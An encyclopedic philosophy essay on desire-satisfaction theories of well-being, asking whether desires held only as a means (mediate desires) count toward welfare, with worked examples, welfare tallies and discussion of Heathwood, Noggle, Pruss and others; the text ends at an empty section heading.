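# Mediate and ultimate desires in preference-satisfaction theories of value

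## What desire-satisfaction theories say, and the two kinds of desire

A theory of well-being, or welfare, explains what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Hedonists say that pleasure does. Objective-list theorists say that several things do, usually including knowledge and friendship, and that these are good for people whatever they think of them. The third main answer is the desire-satisfaction theory, also called the preference-satisfaction or desire-fulfilment theory. On this view, it is good in itself for a person to get what she desires, and bad in itself for her to desire something and not get it.

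Philosophers have discussed the desire-satisfaction theory since Plato, mostly to argue against it. In the *Gorgias*, Callicles claims that a man who means to live properly should let his desires grow as large as they will and satisfy them all, and Socrates tries to refute him. The theory gained a large following only in the twentieth century, above all among economists. Chris Heathwood, a philosopher and one of the theory's main defenders, recounts part of this history in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014). In 1920, A. C. Pigou still took welfare to consist of states of consciousness. He could not measure those directly, so he used money to measure desires, and treated desires as evidence of the states of consciousness behind them. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and took welfare to be the satisfaction of desires.

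Desire theories are attractive because they explain why different things can be good for different people. If one sister wants a house full of children and the other wants to be left alone with her telescope, it is hard to believe that either would gain much from getting what the other wants. A desire theory explains this by holding that each sister's own desires determine what is good for her. The economist John Harsanyi called this principle "preference autonomy", meaning that the final test of what is good for an individual can only be that individual's own wants. The philosopher Peter Railton made a related but more cautious claim, that nothing is good in itself for a person if it would not appeal to her at all even when she was thinking rationally and knew what she was getting.

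Heathwood suspects that most people who accept Railton's principle do so because it simply seems right, and an objective-list theorist can reply that it doesn't seem right to her. If she offers knowledge and friendship as examples of goods for everyone, a desire theorist can explain why they look that way, since nearly everyone wants them. For the rare person with no interest in friendship, Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that friendship does him no good as that it does. This seems to leave the two theories evenly matched, which is enough to make the desire theory worth working out in detail.

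### Desires and their satisfaction

Most philosophers take a desire to be an attitude towards a state of affairs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea. She probably wouldn't be satisfied by owning a cup of tea she never drinks, or by drinking one years from now. Presumably she wants it to be the case that she drinks a cup of tea soon, and "Nora wants tea" is short for that. Some philosophers disagree and think that a person or an owl can want a plain object. But even when an owl wants a vole, there seems to be a fact about which outcome would satisfy it, and a longer description of the desired state of affairs captures that fact.

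A desire is satisfied when the desired state of affairs obtains, and frustrated when it does not. The person need not feel satisfied or even know that the desire has been satisfied. The term can be confusing because "satisfaction" also names a feeling in ordinary English. If a medical student gets the career she wanted and is miserable in it, her desire for the career is still satisfied.

One might object that the student never got what she really wanted, which was a career she would enjoy. That may well be true of many real students, since people usually want more than they say. If Nora asks for tea and is handed a cup laced with arsenic, she can fairly complain that this was not what she had in mind. But if every disappointment showed that the desire had a hidden condition about enjoyment, nobody could ever get what she wanted and be unhappy with it, and the desire theory would become a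 theory about feeling pleased. So it must be possible that the student wanted to be a doctor, with no condition about enjoyment, and became one.

A desire theorist can still agree that her life is going badly. She presumably has other desires, such as not to be exhausted or dread Mondays, and her career frustrates them every week. She may also have stopped wanting to be a doctor. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) requires that a person still want the thing while she has it. If she wants fame today but no longer cares about it when she becomes famous tomorrow, then on his version her desire has not been satisfied in the relevant sense.

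### Wanting for the sake of something else

People want some things for their own sake. Pleasure is the standard example, but many people also seem to want their children to flourish or their team to win for its own sake. Such a desire is an *ultimate* desire, also called "intrinsic", "basic" or "final" in the literature. A *mediate* desire is one that a person has for the sake of another desire, because its object is a means to, a part of, or a sign of the other desire's object. A desire can be both, as when a father wants his son to do well for the son's sake and also because the father sleeps badly when his son is in trouble. The difficult cases in the debate concern desires that are only mediate.

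There is little controversy about how mediate desires arise. Someone already wants one thing, comes to believe that a second thing would make the first more likely or would amount to having it, and so wants the second as well. In a rational person, other things equal, the new desire is stronger the more she wants the first thing and the more useful the second seems. A mediate desire therefore depends on a belief, which can be wrong. This suggests a rough test for telling the two kinds of desire apart, which is whether the person would still want the thing if she were convinced that it would do nothing for her further aim.

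The relation between the two objects can be causal, as when a skier wants snow in the mountains because it will make for good skiing. Snow is then a *means* to good skiing, and this is the kind of case most people think of first.

The object may instead be *part* of what the person ultimately wants. Suppose a drunk is singing under my window. I would like to yell at him, but I also want, for its own sake, to be a civil and tolerant person, so I want not to yell. Keeping quiet is itself civil behaviour, not a way to produce civility later. Philosophers who want a separate name for such desires call them "realizer" desires.

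The relation may also be that of a *sign* to what it indicates. A patient wants clear test results because they would indicate that she is healthy, which is what she cares about, but the results don't make her healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives the medical test as an example of something that is good only because of something else but isn't a means to it. The entry is about value, but the point applies to desire too.

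Most authors call all three "instrumental", which is harmless for many purposes. But this can hide a difference in how easily someone can get the mediate object without the ultimate one. Snow can fall without the skiing happening. This is harder with a part, since whoever has a part of what she wants has at least some of it, though that part may be worth nothing without the rest. It is easiest with a sign, since anyone with access to the laboratory's computer can give the patient clear results without affecting her health.

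"For the sake of" has another use that should be kept separate from this one. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, points out that people want things for the sake of persons as well as for the sake of further aims. Suppose a woman is up for an award and her father badly wants her to win. She may accuse him of wanting it for his own sake and not for hers. Whichever is true, he wants the same outcome, and he may want it equally strongly. Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett thinks this leaves out the "target", the person for whose sake one has the desire. In Barrett's notation, D(A, x, s) becomes D(A, x, s, t).

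One might try to explain the father's two desires with the ultimate and mediate kinds alone. Perhaps the selfish father ultimately wants a warm glow of parental success, the unselfish one ultimately wants his daughter to feel hers, and the award is a means in both cases. Barrett grants that this may work for the award, but replies that the difference remains even when the thing desired isn't a means to anything. If a friend's child is in danger and you ultimately want the child to be safe, you might want this for the child's sake, for your friend's, or for nobody's in particular. The argument depends on finding these three possibilities intelligible, and a stubborn opponent could keep looking for a further desire behind each. Still, it is enough to show that "for its own sake" and "for my own sake" mean different things, since a desire can be ultimate and have somebody else as its target.

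Barrett needs the distinction for a different problem from the one about means and ends. Suppose I talk to a stranger on a train and come to want his illness cured. He recovers years later and I never hear of it. The definition of satisfaction appears to commit the desire theorist to saying that my life has gone better, which most people find incredible. Barrett proposes that something is good for me to the extent that I want it for *my* sake. If he is right, the stranger's cure isn't good for me, even if my desire for it was ultimate, because I wanted it for his sake.

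### Adding up a life

The simplest version of the theory comes with a formula, which Heathwood states for ultimate desires only, as nearly all desire theorists do. Each satisfied desire is worth as much as the desire is intense. Each frustrated desire is worth minus its intensity. The welfare in a life, or in a stretch of one, is the sum:

$$W = \sum_{\text{satisfied}} i(d) \;-\; \sum_{\text{frustrated}} i(d)$$

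Here *i(d)* is the intensity of the desire *d*. Philosophers tend to treat intensity as a basic psychological fact. Economists more often derive it from a person's preferences among gambles, so that "she wants this twice as much" is shorthand for a pattern in those preferences. The formula works with either account, as long as the account yields numbers. Instead of summing, one can say that the best life is the one the person most wants to lead as a whole, even if it contains fewer satisfied desires.

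In one of Heathwood's examples, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that, unknown to him, is polluted. Suppose his desire to quench his thirst has intensity 5, he also wants not to be sick (4) and to go out tomorrow (6), and all three desires are ultimate. The formula gives him 5 − 4 − 6 = −5 if he drinks and −5 + 4 + 6 = 5 if he stays thirsty. Drinking is clearly bad for him overall, but quenching his thirst still counts in favor of drinking. Heathwood thinks this is right, and he asks the reader to consider the few minutes after the drink, before the sickness sets in. During that time, the man is having a better time than he would if he had stayed thirsty. A desire theorist who says that satisfying a desire is good for someone usually means only that it is good in itself, not that it is good all things considered.

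The example also raises the question of whether to count the desires of the man at the river or those of a better-informed version of him. Actualist theories count the desires people have, while idealised theories count those they would have if they were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) saw a consensus among defenders of desire-satisfaction theories in favour of idealising. James Griffin objects to idealising on the grounds that giving a man caviar does not benefit him if he would want it only after training his palate.

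Neither version settles how to count mediate desires. In the patient example, suppose she wants to be healthy with intensity 5 and wants clear results with intensity 3, purely as a sign of health. The laboratory mixes up the samples, so her results are clear although she is ill. If only ultimate desires count, her score is −5. If the desire for clear results also counts, her score is 3 − 5 = −2, and the mix-up has made her better off than an accurate report would have, apart from any peace of mind it gives her. We can call a satisfied mediate desire *decisive* if its satisfaction makes the person better off in itself, whether or not any further desire is satisfied.

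Heathwood wrote in 2005 that all parties to the debate seemed to agree that only ultimate desires count, but by Heathwood (2019), *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, he had begun to doubt it. One reason to exclude mediate desires is that when one thing is good only because it leads to a second, and the second only because it leads to a third, all the value seems to lie in the third, so a shortcut that skipped the second would lose nothing.

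Suppose that nobody mixed up the patient's samples, and that a well-meaning friend altered the report to cheer her up. The friend has *bypassed the world*, which means producing the experience, belief, desire or measurement that normally goes with success without bringing about what the person originally wanted. Philosophers have imagined a machine that does this for a whole life by supplying the experience of every success. Whether bypassing the world can ever satisfy a desire seems to depend on what the person ultimately wanted. If the patient ultimately wanted to be healthy, the definition of satisfaction rules it out, because she is not healthy. But if all she ever wanted was to stop worrying, her friend has satisfied that desire.

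## Getting the means without the end: the music player and the trip to Alaska

People can get a means without its end, just as the patient with the mixed-up samples got a sign of health without being healthy. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood wants to turn on his CD player, but only because he wants to hear the Pixies, a rock band. In his view, he is better off only if he hears them. Suppose that he presses the button and the display lights up, but no music plays because the laser has failed. The player is on, so his desire to turn it on is satisfied by the usual definition, yet his evening seems no better for it.

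Christoph Fehige and Ulla Wessels describe a stranger case, in which Mara wants to go to Alaska only because she wants to see the pineapple plantations there, but Alaska has none. If Mara gets to Alaska, she has satisfied one of her desires, but it is hard to see how this benefits her. The skier who wants snow in the mountains can end up in the same position without being mistaken about geography. In Heathwood's version of that example, the snow falls but she has had to cancel her trip.

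Requiring that a person still want the thing while she has it does not fully resolve these cases. Mara will presumably stop wanting to be in Alaska when she hears the truth about the pineapples, but she may not hear it for a day or two. Until then she is in Alaska and wants to be there, so she meets the requirement.

Most desire theorists therefore accept the rule that only ultimate desires count, so mediate desires add nothing and subtract nothing. Heathwood cites Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) and Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) for this rule. Later, in 2019, he called it orthodox and cited Henry Sidgwick and G. H. von Wright as earlier sources. He has also remarked that philosophers usually accept it uncritically. There are two separate arguments for the rule, one about cases where the end is not achieved and another that applies even when it is.

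### When the end fails

The argument from failure is that a means is worth nothing in itself if it doesn't lead to what the person wanted it for. Heathwood's definition of intrinsic badness suggests a way to test this claim. Something is bad in itself for a person if a life that contains it is worse for her than an otherwise identical life without it. We can test for goodness in the same way.

On two evenings, the music lover presses the button on his way to the kitchen, where a long phone call keeps him until bedtime. No music plays on either evening. The player is on throughout the first, but on the second a blown fuse keeps it off. He never finds out which evening was which. His desire to hear the band and his desire for the player to be on each have intensity 10. If both desires count, the first evening scores 10 − 10 = 0 and the second scores −10 − 10 = −20. But the fuse seems to have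 made no difference to how well the evening went for him. If only his ultimate desire to hear the band counts, both evenings score −10.

The test works only if we keep the person's other desires the same. If Mara loves the glaciers, her trip did her some good, but only because she enjoyed something else she found there, and the rule allows for that. Heathwood discusses a similar complication, starting with someone who takes a drug because he expects it to make him feel mellow and relaxed, but feels no different. Heathwood agrees that nothing has gone well for him. Heathwood then imagines a recovering heroin addict who has come to find the preparation and the injection appealing in themselves. If the drug has no effect on her, he thinks she still gets a small benefit from the ritual. Taking the drug is probably bad for her on the whole, since she also wanted the high and wanted not to give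 in.

Heathwood explains the difference by what each person is "genuinely attracted" to, his term for wanting something because it appeals to you. The distinction between ultimate and mediate desires gives the same answer here, because the first person wanted to take the drug only as a means, while the addict also wanted the ritual for its own sake.

The argument from failure is less convincing when the mediate object is part of the end. Suppose a woman wants to hear the whole of a song cycle, and wants to hear the first half because it is half of the cycle. The lights fail at the interval and the concert ends. Hearing the first half may still have benefited her. A defender of the rule can say that she benefited because she got half of something she ultimately wanted. This seems right to me, but it means that a desire can be satisfied to a degree, whereas the simple formula counts every desire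 as either satisfied or frustrated. A defender who gives this answer therefore has to change the formula as well as adopt the rule.

### Counting one good twice

Now suppose that the CD player works. The music lover turns it on and hears the band. If both of his desires count, he gets 10 + 10 = 20. But hearing the band was the only thing he wanted for its own sake, and he wanted it with intensity 10. If a neighbour had put on the same album first, the music lover would have lost interest in his own player and scored 10. It is odd that hearing the album should be worth half as much to him because his neighbour played it.

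The problem gets worse as plans get longer. Ines and Olav both want to hear a certain singer, with intensity 10. Ines lives across the road from the concert hall, so she only has to buy a ticket. Olav lives on an island, so he has to get the day off, catch the ferry, catch the train, find the hall and buy a ticket. They care about these steps only as a way to the concert. Both are rational and sure that each step is necessary and that the plan will work, so they want each step as strongly as they want the concert. The table gives their scores on the summative formula if they complete every step. In the bad outcome, the singer falls ill after they have bought their tickets.

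| Which desires count | Outcome | Ines, one step | Olav, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All desires | She sings | 10 + 10 = 20 | 50 + 10 = 60 |
| All desires | She falls ill | 10 − 10 = 0 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Only ultimate desires | She sings | 10 | 10 |
| Only ultimate desires | She falls ill | −10 | −10 |

If all desires count, Olav gains three times as much from the same concert as Ines does. He is also better off travelling all day and missing the singer (40) than Ines is crossing the road and hearing her (20). Under the rule, each of them gets 10 for hearing the singer and −10 for missing her.

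One might keep counting mediate desires but give them less weight. Suppose each step counts for a tenth of its intensity. Then Olav gets 15 from a successful evening and Ines gets 11, and after a cancellation he has −5 and she has −9. The gap is smaller, but some gap remains for any weight above zero. One could instead divide a fixed amount among the steps, so that Olav's five steps are worth 2 each and Ines's single step is worth 10. Both then get 20 if the singer performs and 0 if she doesn't. The number of steps no longer matters, but both still get 20 for a concert they wanted with intensity 10, and after a cancellation both are as well off as someone who never cared about the concert.

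It is also unclear how many steps a plan has. Olav's walk from the station could count as one step or as a dozen turnings. If he anxiously forms a separate desire about every corner, counting all his desires would make him better off than a relaxed man who takes the same walk.

Reaching a summit on foot does seem to be worth more to a climber than going up by helicopter, so someone might object that a long effort can make success better. But most climbers want to climb the mountain for its own sake, and a helicopter wouldn't give them that. Olav, by contrast, would readily have taken a helicopter to the concert.

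The two arguments support the rule only in combination. A desire theorist could avoid the conclusion about Mara by counting mediate desires only when the person also reaches the end, but Olav would still get 60 for his concert. Or she could count them only when the person doesn't reach the end. Then nobody would score twice for one success, but Mara would get credit for a pointless trip to Alaska. Leaving out mediate desires avoids both results.

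### What a means is still worth

It still makes sense to care about means. A working CD player is useful to someone who wants to hear music, just as a person can need a key only to open a door. Turning on a working player can easily be good all things considered, although it is worth nothing in itself.

When it is uncertain whether the end will follow, we can measure the value of a means by how much it raises the chance of the end. If a person wants something with intensity *i* and has probability *p* of getting it, the expected contribution to her welfare is

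$$p \cdot i - (1-p)\cdot i = (2p-1)\,i.$$

Suppose the music lover's desire to hear the Pixies tonight has an intensity of 10. If he leaves his player off, he has a 5% chance of hearing them, since the neighbour sometimes plays them. If he turns it on, his chance is 95%. His expected value is 0.5 − 9.5 = −9 with the player off and 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 with it on, so turning it on is worth 18. This is more than the 10 he would get from hearing the band because the formula also subtracts 10 if he doesn't hear them, which puts success and failure 20 apart. In general, raising the probability by Δ*p* is worth 2*i*Δ*p*, where *i* is the intensity of the desire.

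All of this value comes from his ultimate desire to hear the band. If the laser is broken, turning the player on doesn't change his chance of hearing the Pixies, so it is worth nothing. He may reasonably have thought it would help when he pressed the button. If so, we can say that turning it on was worth 18 given what he believed, but nothing given the facts.

The same calculation explains why Olav has some reason to be pleased when he catches the ferry. Suppose each of his five steps has a 90% chance of working out if the earlier ones have, and ignore the small chance that the singer falls ill. Before he starts, his chance of hearing her is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, which gives him an expected score of 1.8. His expected score rises to 3.1 when he gets the day off, 4.6 when he catches the ferry, 6.2 when he catches the train, 8 when he finds the hall and 10 when he has his ticket.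 Ines has only one such step to take, so she starts at 8. On this way of counting, a long plan with many chances to fail is a disadvantage, as one would expect. If the singer does fall ill, Olav ends up with −10, like Ines, even if his expected score had reached 10.

If he enjoyed looking forward to the concert, he got something out of having had such a good chance of hearing the singer. Apart from that enjoyment, I don't see what the chance is worth to him after she has cancelled, though some people may feel that it is worth something.

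### Is the false belief to blame?

Another explanation of what went wrong for Mara is that her desire depended on a false belief about Alaska. One might think that satisfying such a desire does a person no good. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, reasons that if he wants a wrench only because he falsely believes it will do a certain job, getting it doesn't really improve his situation. So it seems that a desire theory should discount desires that rest on false beliefs.

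Noggle thinks that the theory isn't viable without this change, but that the change makes further ones hard to resist. If it is a mistake to want something because of a false belief, it also seems to be a mistake *not* to want something because of one. In one of his examples, Cathy would love to have a cat but falsely believes that she is allergic. In another, Dave is lonely and has no false beliefs about cats, because he has never thought of getting one. To say that a cat would be good for Dave, it seems we must count the desires he would have with full information.

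But information may not be enough either. Someone can believe his friends that opera would enrich his life and still not want to go until he has heard some. Some tastes also take training, and a shy man may have to change his character before he could enjoy being a comedian. If we keep adding such requirements, we end up with an "ideal observer" who has had every experience and has considered every option from the point of view of every person one might become. Noggle objects that it is hard to see why the desires of such a being should matter to the actual person. People liked the desire theory because it tied a person's good to what *she* cares about, and the ideal observer seems to remove that connection. He proposes to limit the idealization with a theory of the self that separates the concerns that make someone who she is from her more peripheral ones.

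Fehige and Wessels have a shorter answer to the case that starts the move from actual to hypothetical desires. Mara's desire to go to Alaska is mediate, so the rule already excludes it. The same goes for the wrench. We get the same verdict without asking what anyone would want if she knew more. Noggle himself notes that discounting a mistaken desire doesn't commit a theory to hypothetical desires, since it can count only actual desires and still leave some out.

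The rule also helps with Dave. He presumably wants company for its own sake, or at least wants not to be lonely, and a cat would satisfy that desire even though he has never thought of getting one. Noggle mentions a strategy of this kind, which appeals to a general desire the person already has. It works less well for opera if the person has no present desire that opera would satisfy. So the rule removes one reason to start down the slope but leaves some of the later cases unresolved.

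Fehige and Wessels are right about Mara and the wrench, but the two repairs can give different results, for instance when the means works. Suppose that Noggle wants the wrench and the finished job, each with intensity 10, and that the wrench fits and he finishes the job. Both desires are satisfied and neither depends on a false belief, so a theory that discounts only misinformed desires gives him a total of 20. Full information wouldn't change this, because a fully informed person with a job to do still wants the right wrench. So a desire theorist who idealises needs the rule as well, or she will count his success twice.

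The two repairs can also disagree when the means fails. Suppose the music lover knows that his old player works nine times out of ten, and he wants to turn it on with intensity 9. Tonight the player lights up but plays no music. None of his beliefs was false, so the false-belief repair still counts his desire to turn it on and gives him 9 − 10 = −1. The rule gives him −10, which seems to be the better answer, since he hears no music. A defender of the false-belief repair could reply that with full information he would have known that the player would fail tonight. But she would then be adding information as well as removing false beliefs, which is the move from Cathy's case to Dave's that Noggle warns about.

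The false-belief repair also sometimes excludes more than the rule does. Heathwood imagines that he craves a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants to eat the pie for its own sake, so the rule doesn't exclude this desire. A theory that counts only informed desires probably would, since he probably wouldn't want the pie if he knew about the allergy. Heathwood prefers to say that eating it is good for him in itself but bad all things considered, as with the polluted river.

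The pie is an easy case for him because the harm comes later, and we can blame the harm instead of the desire. Cases where nothing bad follows are harder. Suppose a woman passionately wants a football club to win, for no further purpose, and came to love the club because she believes her grandfather played for it. He didn't, and she would drop the club at once if she knew. The club wins the cup. The win did nothing for her if we discount desires that rest on false beliefs, but it was good for her if we exclude only mediate desires. I lean towards the second answer because she wanted the win for its own sake, but others will feel that her devotion was a mistake from the start. The cases of Mara and the wrench don't settle the matter, since the desires in them are mediate.

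### Are there any merely mediate desires?

The rule that a theory should leave out mediate desires assumes that people have them. Murphy doubts this. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell cites Murphy's doubt as a reason to stay neutral about the rule, which would be misleading if there were no such desires.

In *Instrumental desire*, Alexander Pruss (2010) presents an argument he got from Murphy, which starts from the idea that desires explain actions. If Mara wants to see pineapple plantations and believes that they are in Alaska, that already explains why she is at the airport, without a further desire to go to Alaska. Pruss leaves open whether this means that there are no mediate desires, or that a mediate desire is just an ultimate desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it.

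We would ordinarily say that Mara wants to go to Alaska, but it isn't clear how much ordinary speech can settle. *Theorizing about desire* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of someone who sees a plastic apple, takes it for a real one and is tempted to eat it. Intuitively, he wants to eat it. But if we want an account of desire on which satisfied desires are good for people, we shouldn't say that he does. We can explain his behaviour just as well by saying that he wants a nice taste and is mistaken about the apple.

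Pruss adds an argument about rationality. Suppose a perfectly rational person wants an end with strength 10 and knows that a certain means is both necessary and sufficient for it. She will then be motivated to pursue the means with a strength of at least 10. A separate desire for the means would add to this, perhaps bringing the total to 20. But it would be irrational to pursue a means more strongly than she wants the end. So a perfectly rational person has no separate desire for the means, and Pruss thinks it plausible that the rest of us don't either. Ines also got 20 when both of her desires counted. Pruss is discussing motivation and the table shows welfare, but in both cases the surplus comes from treating the desire for the means as additional to the desire for the end.

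Heath White disagrees with Pruss in the comments and denies that desires add up in this way. He doesn't think of them as hydraulic forces and is suspicious of the notion of motivational strength. He adds that he knows how to get many things he wants but isn't seriously motivated to do what it takes. For example, he wants money and could get it by stealing from his employer. Pruss replies that White has stronger reasons not to steal.

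Pruss's other argument is about changes of mind. Suppose an instrumental desire is a separate state from the desire for the end, and a person can have an instrumental desire only if she believes its object is a means to something she wants. Mara now reads an encyclopedia and loses her belief about the plantations. Desires usually have some inertia, so a separate desire to go to Alaska should last at least a little longer than the belief. It would presumably still be instrumental. But then she has an instrumental desire for something she no longer believes is a means, which contradicts the assumption. Pruss concludes that the desire was never separate.

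White replies that she might still believe that going to Alaska is a means to *something* she wants, even if she has given up on pineapples. Pruss likes this reply, but asks what happens if she gives up that belief too. I think one could also reject the assumption that a mediate desire always comes with a belief about means. People sometimes walk into a shop for batteries, forget what they wanted them for and buy them anyway. Perhaps they vaguely believe that the batteries are good for something, but it seems just as natural to say that they still want the batteries without any such belief.

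White also compares mediate desires to derived beliefs, and I find this more persuasive than his other points. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, may conclude that the match is off. Nobody thinks that this conclusion is just the other two beliefs put together; it is a third belief, derived from them. White thinks that all three arguments against mediate desires would work equally well against derived beliefs, which shows that something is wrong with the arguments. A supporter of Murphy would have to explain why desires are different.

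A desire theorist can get the same results in the cases so far whether or not Murphy is right. If Murphy is right, Mara's only desire was to see pineapple plantations, and it was frustrated. Olav's only desire was to hear the singer. The simple formula then gives the right totals without a special rule, and the table's scores of 60 and 40 come from listing desires that Olav never had. Noggle would also have nothing to discount in the wrench case, since the mistake would lie entirely in the belief. If Murphy is wrong, a desire theorist needs the special rule to get these results.

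The doubt matters more if some people seem to benefit from getting a means whatever comes of it. If the rule is right, this can't happen while they want the thing only as a means. Murphy's supporters would have to say that these people wanted it for its own sake all along, which can be hard to tell. If Olav takes the ferry to concerts every month for ten years, for example, he may no longer know whether he would miss the crossing. Heathwood's later doubt about the rule comes from a case in which this is hard to tell. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, gives the difficulty of telling the two kinds of desire apart as another reason for staying neutral, and cites the same page of Parfit that Heathwood cites in support of the rule.

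## When getting the means seems to be enough: the report card and the miser

Mara gains nothing from reaching Alaska, but sometimes getting a thing wanted only as a means does seem good for a person. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood imagines a father who very strongly wants to see A's on his son's report card, and the son earns straight A's. This is plausibly good for the father. Yet he may want the A's only as a means, even if he would have to think for a while to work out why they matter so much to him. If so, satisfying a mediate desire can itself benefit someone, and the rule that only ultimate desires count is false.

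Heathwood uses this case to suggest why the rule worries him and doesn't claim to have refuted it. The case is also a little harder to judge than the music player, where no music played at all. The son did earn the grades, so the father is probably also getting some of whatever he ultimately wants, such as for his son to be learning something.

Heathwood brings up the rule because of a man who is giving up smoking. For a month he has intense cravings almost constantly, and he resists them because he knows cigarettes cause cancer. At every moment he gets what he most wants, which is not to smoke. Suppose this desire has strength 9 each day and the craving has strength 7. If both count, he scores 9 − 7 = 2 a day, which makes it a mildly good month. But he would say the month was very hard and that he never wants another like it.

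The benefit of quitting comes decades later, when the smoker doesn't get cancer. Heathwood therefore supposes that the man dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm at the end of the month, so he never gets that benefit and would have been better off smoking. The rule gives the right answer here. Not smoking was only a means to staying healthy, so the 9 isn't counted and he scores −7 a day. Heathwood was tempted by this solution until he thought about fathers and report cards. The smoker and the father each satisfy a mediate desire, but only the father seems to benefit.

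### Wanting something and finding it attractive

Heathwood replaces the rule with one that counts only desires of genuine attraction. He introduces the idea with an example from Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, Gosling badly wants to go for a walk. Then a note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on his company. Gosling goes to see him with a sinking heart, and says later that he didn't want to visit the man at all. Someone could reply that nobody forced him, so he must have wanted the visit more than the walk. Both remarks seem true, but they contradict each other unless "want" has two senses.

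To want something in what Heathwood calls the behavioral sense is to be disposed to act so as to get it. A person wants, in this sense, to do whatever she does voluntarily, and how much she wants to do it depends on what she would choose it over. In the other sense, she wants something when it appeals to her, so that she is at least slightly enthusiastic about it and tends to view it with pleasure. The strength of this desire is the degree of the appeal. People can voluntarily do things they don't want to do in this second sense, as Gosling did. The second sense covers more than bodily urges, since a person can be genuinely attracted to getting a job offer or to her candidate's winning an election.

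The smoker finds cigarettes very appealing and abstains grimly because he believes he should. Since not smoking has no appeal for him, only his craving counts, and the month is bad for him. The father is keen to see the A's, so his desire counts even if he wants them as a means.

Heathwood thinks that people are usually attracted to the things they want for their own sake, but that they can also want something for its own sake without being attracted to it, or be attracted to something without wanting it for its own sake. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man has no further purpose in doing so and, on Heathwood's reading, no enthusiasm for it. If this state is a desire, it is an ultimate one.

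| | Genuinely attractive | Merely pursued |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted for its own sake | A fan's team wins: counts on both views | The radio is on: counts only under the rule |
| Wanted only as a means | The father sees A's: counts only for Heathwood | The smoker doesn't smoke: counts on neither view |

It is hard to see what the man gains from a house full of radios, which favours Heathwood's view over the rule. Heathwood also gives a more ordinary example. You and a friend are both longing for the last slice of pizza, and you let your friend have it by saying that you couldn't eat another thing. You would make the same choice again, but you crave the slice all evening. You made a sacrifice, and Heathwood can explain why: the pizza was what appealed to you. But if you wanted to be generous for its own sake, the rule seems to imply that you acted in your own interest, because you satisfied a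 desire that was stronger than your craving. Heathwood adds that if your friend's enjoyment does appeal to you, and you would have felt guilty eating the slice yourself, giving it away may well have been best for you.

One objection to the proposal is that attraction is harder to measure than desire in the behavioral sense, which economists like because people's choices reveal it. Heathwood replies that a theory of welfare isn't more likely to be true because it makes welfare easy to measure. Mariqueo-Russell raises the more serious objection that people with anhedonia may feel little enthusiasm for anything they pursue. At least in mild cases, it would be strange if getting what they wanted did them no good.

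Heathwood considers a more extreme case, a rational being that plays chess to win but doesn't mind at all if it loses. He thinks that winning does such a being no good, and warns against picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who has feelings. He may be right about a being to whom nothing matters, but some things do matter to a person with mild anhedonia. Heathwood could say that her attractions are faint but real. Then getting what she wants would benefit her only slightly, which still seems too little.

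Mariqueo-Russell also doubts that there are two kinds of desire here, since the same desire can lose its appeal and later regain it. This objection matters less because Heathwood allows that there may be a single state with two magnitudes, its influence on the will and its emotional force. His theory would then depend on the emotional force.

The father's case works only if people can find something genuinely attractive while wanting it merely as a means. Heathwood's discussion of the drug that had no effect makes this less obvious. He says the man was attracted to feeling relaxed, not to taking the drug. A defender of the rule can likewise say that the father was attracted to his son's doing well, not to the A's. Heathwood thinks attraction tends to spread to things closely associated with what already attracts us, but his example is the addict's ritual, and the rule also counts the addict's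 desire for that ritual.

Still, there seem to be cases in between. Someone who opens a letter offering a place at medical school may be thrilled to have it, but the thrill disappears if she notices that it is addressed to her neighbour. Getting the letter seems to have attracted her, though entirely because of what she thought it meant. The father could be like this, and then Heathwood and the rule do disagree about him. But if attractions of this sort count, a person who gets excited at every stage of a plan gains extra welfare for a single success, much as Olav did.

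### Other reasons why the father might benefit

A defender of the rule can accept that the father benefits if she can find an ultimate desire of his that the report card satisfies. The simplest suggestion is that he also wants the A's for their own sake. Some parents do seem to care about grades this way, as a collector cares about having the full set. Heathwood says that the father might have to think before explaining why the A's matter to him. This is at best weak evidence that he doesn't want them mainly for some further purpose, since people can lose track of their reasons for wanting something and still want it only as a means. And on Barrett's view, the A's still aren't good for the father if he wants them purely for his son's sake.

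He may also have desires that Heathwood's description leaves out. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, defends the desire theory against several counterexamples by looking for desires that real people in those situations would have, even if they weren't thinking about them. For Yu, a person desires something if she is disposed to act in ways she believes will bring it about, or to feel enthusiasm when she thinks of it. Yu applies this to the stranger on the train. If you want the stranger cured, you probably also want to know whether he is cured, and you never find out. Yu thinks that you benefit from the cure, but that your frustrated desire to know cancels part of the benefit and makes it easy to overlook.

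Yu doesn't discuss the report card, but satisfying the same desire would benefit the father too. A man who wants his son to do well will normally want to know how his son is doing, and he learns this from the card. The rule counts this desire only if it is at least partly ultimate. That seems realistic, since many parents would want to know even if they could do nothing about it. The father may also want to stop worrying.

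Yu's strategy partly answers the objection that anyone can protect a theory by inventing desires until the total comes out right. The desires it appeals to must be psychologically realistic, and desires affect what people do and feel. If the father leaves the envelope unopened for a week and doesn't wonder about it, he has no strong desire to know what is inside, and this explanation of why he benefits fails.

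The last possible explanation is the father's pleasure, which a hedonist counts as good in itself. A desire theorist can agree that it is good for him, because the father also wants to feel pleased for its own sake. Heathwood's view of pleasure makes this explanation hard to separate from his own. He thinks that if you are genuinely attracted to something and at the same time believe you have it, you thereby take pleasure in it. His argument about welfare doesn't depend on this view, but if it is true, a father who is keen on A's and believes he sees them is bound to be pleased. So we can't tell from the original case whether the satisfied attraction does him good or only the pleasure does.

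### The wrong grades

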